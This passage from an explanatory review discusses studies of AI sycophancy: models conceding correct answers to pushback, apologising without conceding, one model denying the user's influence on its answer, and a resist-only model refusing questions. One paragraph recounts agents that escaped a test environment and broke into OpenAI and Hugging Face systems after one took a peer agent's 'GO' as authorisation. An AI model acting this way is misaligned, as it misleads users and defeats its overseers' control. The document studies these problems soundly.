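In a separate conversation, the model chose between four options, one of which was right. The user then suggested a fifth option, and the model had to keep its answer or switch. The fifth option was always wrong, so switching could never improve the answer. Like the insincere users in the bare-objection model, this user objected whether the model was right or wrong.

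On average, the models switched answers on 10 to 29 per cent of the questions they had answered consistently, depending on the subject, and on 30 to 40 per cent of the others. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B in economics, where it switched on 7 per cent of the questions it had answered consistently and 77 per cent of the rest. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14 and 30 per cent in business, but 17 and 18 per cent in medical diagnosis.

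Guo and colleagues reserve the term "pure sycophancy" for cases in which a model switches despite answering consistently, and argue that other studies overestimate sycophancy by counting every switch. They are right that uncertainty matters, but a model can answer consistently without being right or having good reason to be confident. In Basta and colleagues' screening, Llama was wrong on about 30 per cent of the questions it answered the same way four times, and Ministral 8B on about 50 per cent. A model with error rates this high should take an objection seriously even when it keeps giving the same answer.

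Llama's results in the two studies also show how much the wording of the pushback matters. Basta and colleagues found that it gave up at least 96 per cent of its right answers, while Guo and colleagues found that it switched on no more than 25 per cent of the questions it had answered consistently. The studies used different questions, but they also made different requests. Guo and colleagues let the model choose between keeping its answer and switching. In Basta and colleagues' study, the user usually said "Please change your answer", which is an instruction as well as an objection. A model that follows that instruction may not have revised its assessment at all.

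### Apologies and real concessions

Scoring replies only by whether the model concedes also leaves out a lot of what the user sees. Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to six kinds of challenge. Some challenges disputed the answer ("That's completely false"), its reasoning or its sources. Others questioned the model's right to give advice ("You're not qualified to advise on this") or warned that its advice could cause harm.

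The models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, for example by apologising or praising the point, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They apologised explicitly in a third of replies, usually without changing their answer. They softened the claim in 18 per cent of replies and dropped it in 15 per cent, but replaced it with a different one in only 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim least often, in 0.8 per cent of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model most often, in 40 per cent.

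A user who wants a screenshot of an assistant backing down may therefore get one even if the answer hasn't changed. A sincere user could also mistake "You're right to question that" for agreement.

When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to a doctor or another outside authority in 57 per cent of replies, compared with 6 per cent when users challenged facts. A referral can be sensible when the assistant can't examine the patient, but it leaves the disagreement unresolved.

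Alnasser and colleagues did not score the replies by whether the original answer was correct, so these results do not show which models responded well. The replies were also difficult to classify. Two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the original claim in 69 per cent of the replies they both checked.

A model's account of why it changed its answer can also be unreliable. Basta and colleagues asked their models whether the user's message had changed their answer. Most models usually said it had, but Ministral 8B denied it in about 30 per cent of cases where it had given up a right answer in response to a user's unsupported assertion. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so the exact figure is uncertain.

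### "Are you sure?" and "The answer is B"

"Are you sure?" only casts doubt on the assistant's answer, while "I believe the answer is B" also offers support for a different one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that small models process these two kinds of message in largely different ways.

The researchers studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. The model processes text in a series of layers, each with many heads. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user stated a mistaken opinion. They then replaced one head's output with its output from a run without the opinion. If this moved the model back towards the right answer, the head had helped to cause the mistake.

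In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, several layers before the model's answer stabilized. This effect came through a small group of early attention heads. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected the model's accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In two other small models, more heads contributed to the effect.

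Mostly the same attention heads mattered when the user stated the opinion in other ways. Eight of the ten heads with the strongest effect were the same when the user proposed a different answer after the model had already given one. Eight were also the same when the user described an answer without naming it, for instance by saying "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen".

When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the heads that mattered only for this message carried information about the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, making room for another. This is plausible, but finding information about an answer in a head doesn't by itself show that the head suppresses it.

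A model that resists one kind of message might therefore still give way to the other. In Basta and colleagues' first study, every user message except the request to double-check named the answer the user wanted, so the results may not apply to someone who just types "That's wrong". Chen and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

### Wrong users and insincere users

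Basta and colleagues describe giving in to a wrong user as conceding to manipulation, but a user can be wrong without being insincere. An honest student who has misremembered a formula could send the same message as someone trying to trick the assistant. The "corrections" in the experiment are also scripted, so the users who are right are no more sincere than those who are wrong.

| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
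|---|---|---|
| Sincere | An accountant spots a mistake in a tax calculation | A diner adds up the bill incorrectly and disputes the total |
| Insincere | Someone makes up a complaint about a missing minus sign, which turns out to be missing | A journalist claims that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch* |

Basta and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both compare the two columns. The climate test and the experiments by Guo and Chen and their colleagues include only users who are wrong, while Alnasser and colleagues vary the kind of challenge. None of these studies compares the two rows.

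A test of sincerity has to vary something the model can observe, such as what the user stands to gain or how the user responds to questions. Running the same script twice and calling one of the users sincere wouldn't be enough, because the model would see identical words. In Basta and colleagues' first study, models asked the user to clarify in about 17 per cent of conversations, counting those with added instructions, but the scripted user never answered. Models asked for clarification in only 9 per cent of conversations with a citation, although they could have asked what the book said.

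A model that is good at telling right users from wrong ones will still concede to pretenders less often than to sincere users, because pretenders object to right answers more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the assistant is right 900 times. Half its users are sincere and judge answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the rest object to everything. If anyone who objects to a wrong answer, even a pretender, names the right one, the selective model would concede to 50 per cent of the sincere users who object and 26 per cent of the pretenders. The compliant model would concede to 98 and 97 per cent respectively.

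The number of pretenders also affects how reluctant a model should be. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold depends on how many objections are to right answers and how many to wrong ones:

best c = ln(objections to right answers / objections to wrong answers) / d'

If all the users in the example were sincere, there would be 90 objections to right answers and 90 to wrong ones, and the best c would be 0. If half are insincere, there are 495 objections to right answers and 95 to wrong ones, and the best c for a model with a d' of 1.6 is about 1.0.

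A benchmark can measure a model's c, but whether that c is too high or too low depends on who the users are. When users simply disagreed, the GPT-6 models had values of 1.08 and 0.92, which would suit the half-insincere group well. The values fell to about −0.1 when users kept repeating themselves, a level that would suit an entirely sincere group. A pretender can cause this drop by sending the same sentence up to five times.

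## What can an assistant do without checking sincerity?

An assistant that can't tell sincere users from insincere ones can still look for a reply that suits both. The main proposal is that it should recheck its answer when a user objects without giving reasons, but change the answer only for grounds that hold up when checked. Basta and colleagues call this evidence-gated revision. It doesn't require the assistant to judge whether the user means the objection.

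Suppose a father asks how much of a medicine to give his daughter, who weighs 44 pounds. The label says 15 milligrams per kilogram. The assistant forgets to convert her weight, multiplies 44 by 15 and answers 660 milligrams. She weighs about 20 kilograms, so the right dose is 300. He might reply in one of three ways:

- "You're wrong." This tells the assistant nothing about the sum, but it should redo it. If it notices the pounds this time, it corrects the dose. If it doesn't, it keeps its answer and asks what looks wrong.
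- "I'm a pharmacist." The assistant can't confirm this, and a pharmacist's licence wouldn't show which step was wrong. It should redo the sum, perhaps more carefully, and again change the dose only if it finds a mistake.
- "You used pounds, not kilograms." The assistant can check this against his first message. It finds the mistake and changes the dose to 300. If it had converted the weight correctly, it would have found that the objection was false and kept its answer.

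A conciliationist can accept this rule because it covers what the assistant answers, not how confident the assistant should be. If nearly all users are sincere, a pharmacist's objection might still greatly lower the assistant's confidence in the dose it gave, and the assistant should then say it is unsure instead of repeating the dose.

The assistant also needs room to reason when it takes a second look. *Room to Reconsider* compares replies of at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) with replies of up to 1,024. After a bare "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the small model Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers to general exam questions with short replies and 43 per cent with long ones. It also abandoned more of its right answers with long replies, 14 per cent compared with 8 per cent. Overall, pushback raised its accuracy by 5.7 points with long replies and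 made no clear difference with short ones.

### Testing the rule as an instruction

Basta and colleagues put the rule in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompt told models to recheck their answer, but not to change it, when a user merely insisted, repeated a claim, cited expertise or said that others agreed. It also told them to rework the problem with any specific argument or fact the user gave, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none.

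The researchers replayed the same conversations with three models under this prompt, a plain prompt, and one that only warned the model not to simply agree with the user. The table shows how often each model conceded to users who claimed expertise.

| Model | Plain prompt: wrong / right users | Warning: wrong / right users | Rule: wrong / right users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% / 99% | 79% / 97% | 11% / 38% |
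| GPT-6 Luna | 7% / 61% | 4% / 49% | 1% / 32% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% / 88% | 65% / 85% | 78% / 87% |

With the rule, Llama almost never gave in to wrong users who claimed expertise, but it also rejected most users who were right. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often, whether users were right or wrong, and Ministral didn't become more selective.

Only Llama got better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, and part of its measured gain probably reflects how poorly it distinguished them before. The rule clearly outperformed the simple warning only when users cited a textbook, where it raised Llama's sensitivity (d') from about 0.3 to 1.2. Even then, Llama conceded to 70 per cent of the wrong users. It also conceded to 78 per cent of wrong users who repeated themselves, although the prompt told it not to change its answer because of repetition.

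Making a model more reluctant can still be worthwhile. The next table applies GPT-6 Luna's figures to the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, where the assistant starts with 900 right answers.

| Users | Right answers at the end, plain prompt | Right answers at the end, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 949 | 928 |
| Half sincere | 925 | 927 |
| None sincere | 901 | 926 |

*Users behave as in the earlier example, and anyone who objects to a wrong answer names the right one.*

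An assistant can therefore follow the rule without checking sincerity, but a developer deciding whether to adopt it still needs a rough idea of how many users are sincere. With these figures, the rule helps a lot if all users are pretending, but results in 21 fewer right answers if none are.

This was a hard test of the rule because the scripted user gave no arguments and answered no questions. Llama's 38 per cent is therefore the result for users who are right but add nothing. A real pharmacist might have mentioned the pounds when asked.

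Other attempts to fix the problem through instructions have also had mixed results. *Room to Reconsider* found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, though only with short replies. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, but made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct and disagree with users more.

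*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared models with and without such instructions. Models that adopted fewer of users' wrong claims also tended to adopt fewer of their right ones, and the correlation was 0.90 among open-weight models. If a model concedes less often after being given an instruction, that is therefore weak evidence that it has become better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

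### Training on good and bad persuasion

Developers can also train models to tell good corrections from bad ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers appeared in it and the rest of the debate, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They used equal numbers of examples where the better reply resisted the other side and where it gave way.

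For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of example. They tested all the models on debates in which half the challenges were wrong and half were right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Correct when the challenge is wrong | Correct when the challenge is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
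| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion became nearly impossible to correct, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved the model's ability both to resist persuasion and to accept correction, although it had learned from debates between much smaller models.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict whether a smaller model with balanced training would switch answers 96 per cent of the time, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. This is close to what the rule requires, and a user gains little by bluffing. But it also means that the model mostly adopts answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, so a user who is right about something surprising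 may fail to change its answer.

These models date from 2024, and later work has found a weakness in this kind of training. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure but accept testimony. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the share of reliable sources the model followed rose from zero to 97 per cent, but the share of worthless sources it rejected, those right only half the time, fell from 85 per cent to zero. They attribute this to the training having rewarded the model for recognising what kind of message it had received, and never for recognising whether the source was reliable.

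To remedy this, they trained the model on examples in which the source states how often it is right. The model should switch to the source's answer only if that figure is higher than its own confidence. For example, a source that is right 75 per cent of the time should overturn an answer the model holds with 70 per cent confidence, but not one it holds with 80. Training on these examples raised the share of correct decisions from 64 to 84 per cent, while stating the rule in a prompt raised it to 72. The trained model also learned to give stated accuracy more weight than prestige, and usually rejected the answer of a senior expert whose stated accuracy was 50 per cent.

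This method comes close to teaching a model conciliationism, but like the philosophers' cases, it assumes honesty. Yang and Yeung found that the model relied on the accuracy stated in the message, not on a separately audited record. A user could falsely claim "I'm right 95 per cent of the time" and have their opinion weighted like an expert's. The method would be safer if someone other than the user supplied the figure, but this model would first have to learn to use that figure over the user's.

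Researchers are also trying to change how models process a conversation without retraining them. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) aims to reduce both sycophancy and stubbornness by steering a model's attention.

### Asking for a reason

An assistant that has rechecked its answer and found nothing wrong can ask the user which part looks mistaken, without accusing anyone of pretending. Most sincere users then need to send only one more message. The father who has noticed the pounds can say so, and the law student playing devil's advocate can explain that she wants to hear the reply to her argument. The journalist who attributes *Middlemarch* to Jane Austen has to invent a reason, which the assistant can then examine.

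When a user disagrees, the assistant can ask "Which step is wrong?" or "What does the textbook say about this?" because it may be able to check the answer. Those questions are more useful than "How do you know?", which encourages the user to claim a credential.

Even one more message can be too much for someone who is in pain or writing in a second language. Some sincere users will give up, and the assistant may infer from their silence that they had no reason for disagreeing.

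An assistant can make it easier for users who disagree to explain why by saying what would change its answer. In the dosage example, it could write, "I used a weight of 44 kilograms and 15 milligrams per kilogram. If either figure is wrong, the dose is wrong too." The father can see the mistake immediately, even if he had only a vague feeling that 660 milligrams was too much.

An assistant that says what would change its decision can also help a pretender. If a shop's assistant says that it would pay for a parcel that arrived broken, the customer may well reply that the parcel arrived broken, even if it didn't. It would be safer for the assistant to say what evidence it needs, such as a photograph, than what the customer has to claim.

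### Verifying actions and leaving opinions open

An assistant can be open to argument about what is true while requiring outside confirmation before it acts. This worked for most of the models that handled email changes in Basta and colleagues' customer-support experiment. The prompt instructed the models to treat the system's report on the customer's verification code as authoritative and not to override it. If the code failed, the prompt allowed them to send a new one or pass the request to a person.

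An assistant that waits for the code doesn't have to think the customer is lying. It could be 95 per cent confident that she owns the account and still refuse to change the address, because a mistake would lock the real owner out. The company can decide how much proof each action needs.

The confirmation has to come from outside the conversation. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which internal OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

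A verification code can show that someone controls an email account, but many facts, such as the severity of a headache, have no equivalent check. An assistant that demands proof nobody could provide will turn everyone away.

### What developers' written rules say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The application labels each message with its source, so users can't gain a developer's authority by claiming to be a developer. Text that a user quotes has no authority by default. The document also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and for clarifying questions where appropriate.

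A model can use this ranking to decide whose instructions to follow without judging anyone's sincerity, but not to decide whose claims are true. A user's authority is a good reason to write a story in which 17 × 24 is 418, but not a good reason to tell the user that 17 × 24 is 418.

OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user's unverified claim is often such a premise, as when a patient justifies a request for antibiotics by saying that his last doctor always prescribed them.

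In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful, and to avoid deceptive actions. An assistant that gave up a correct answer just to please a user would fall short of this. But honesty alone doesn't determine how much weight an assistant should give a stranger's word. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi raises questions about the document, including how to handle claims of authority.

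### Users who know something they cannot prove

Some sincere users are right but have no reason an assistant can check. A woman says her new pill makes her dizzy, though the assistant knows of no such side effect. A resident says the bridge on a suggested route closed this morning. A pharmacist with thirty years' experience feels a dose is too high, but can't immediately say why. An assistant following a strict version of the rule would give their objections no more weight than the journalist's.

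This is a serious drawback, because conciliationism is largely about listening to such people. Peter van Inwagen defended standing firm by appealing to insights that people can't put into words, but here the user may be the one with the insight. In Basta and colleagues' test, the rule led GPT-6 Luna to turn away 29 more of every 100 users who were right and claimed expertise, and Llama to turn away 61 more.

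Their prompt does make one exception, telling the model to accept "facts that only the user could know about their own situation". This covers the woman's dizziness, but not the bridge, which other people can see, or the pharmacist's feeling about someone else's dose.

The exception also needs a limit, because the woman is the best witness to her dizziness but not to its cause. An assistant should accept that she is dizzy and reconsider whether the pill caused it, but it may still conclude that another cause is more likely.

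Insincere users can use the exception too. Someone who wants opioids can falsely report terrible pain, and a customer who wants a refund can falsely say the parcel arrived broken. Basta and colleagues did not test such claims, since their scripted messages contained no facts about the user's situation beyond a job or credentials.

### When to take a user's word

How much proof an assistant should ask for depends partly on which mistake would be worse. It should act on a claim if:

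probability that the claim is true > cost of accepting a false claim / (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

Suppose a patient says she is allergic to penicillin, and nothing in her record confirms it. If the assistant wrongly believes her, she may get a less suitable antibiotic, but if it wrongly disbelieves her, she could die. If the second mistake is 99 times as bad, the assistant should act on her claim as long as it is more than 1 per cent likely to be true. If she instead says, again without proof, that the allergy in her record is a mistake, wrongly believing her becomes the worse error. The assistant should then be more than 99 per cent sure she is right before it recommends penicillin, so her word alone is not enough.

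High stakes can also make a bare objection useful. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent confident that a dose is correct, and half its users are sincere. An objection can then at most double the odds that the dose is wrong, raising the chance of a mistake from 1 per cent to about 2. The assistant has no reason to change the dose, but it might well advise the father to call a pharmacy before giving the medicine.

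It also matters who is harmed if the claim is false. A resident who lies about the bridge mostly gives herself a longer drive, so she has little reason to lie. The assistant can say that its map shows the bridge as open and suggest another route in case it isn't. A customer who lies about a parcel gains at the shop's expense. But this is only a rough guide to honesty, because someone who lies to get opioids may be the person the drugs harm.

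| Claim | Is the user the best witness? | Who pays if it is false? | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This pill makes me dizzy" | Of the dizziness, but not its cause | Mostly the user | Accept the symptom and reconsider the pill |
| "The bridge closed this morning" | Better placed than the assistant | Mostly the user | Offer a second route |
| "The parcel arrived broken" | Yes | The shop | Pay small claims, and ask for a photograph for large ones |
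| "I'm a pharmacist, and that dose is too high" | Not of the sum | The child | Redo the sum, and advise a check before giving the medicine |
| "My essay is A-grade work" | No | The college and other students | Ask which part of the essay the mark overlooks |

A shop can work out how many false claims it can afford. In the earlier example, 100 customers with valid claims and 300 with false ones objected to a refusal. Suppose each refund is £20, and refusing a valid claim costs the shop £80 in lost business. Paying everyone wastes £6,000 on false claims, while refusing everyone costs £8,000, so the shop should pay even though three-quarters of the claims are false. If word spreads and 500 people make false claims, paying everyone wastes £10,000, and refusing everyone becomes cheaper. The shop could limit false claims by allowing each customer one refund a year without proof, which would still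 cover most honest customers.

Each exception gives users another kind of claim to try. A student who can't get an A by praising her essay might say that she was ill when she wrote it. The college's assistant can't tell from the essay whether she was, and she knows best how she felt. The assistant could leave the mark alone, since her illness doesn't change the quality of the essay, and refer her to whoever decides on extensions.
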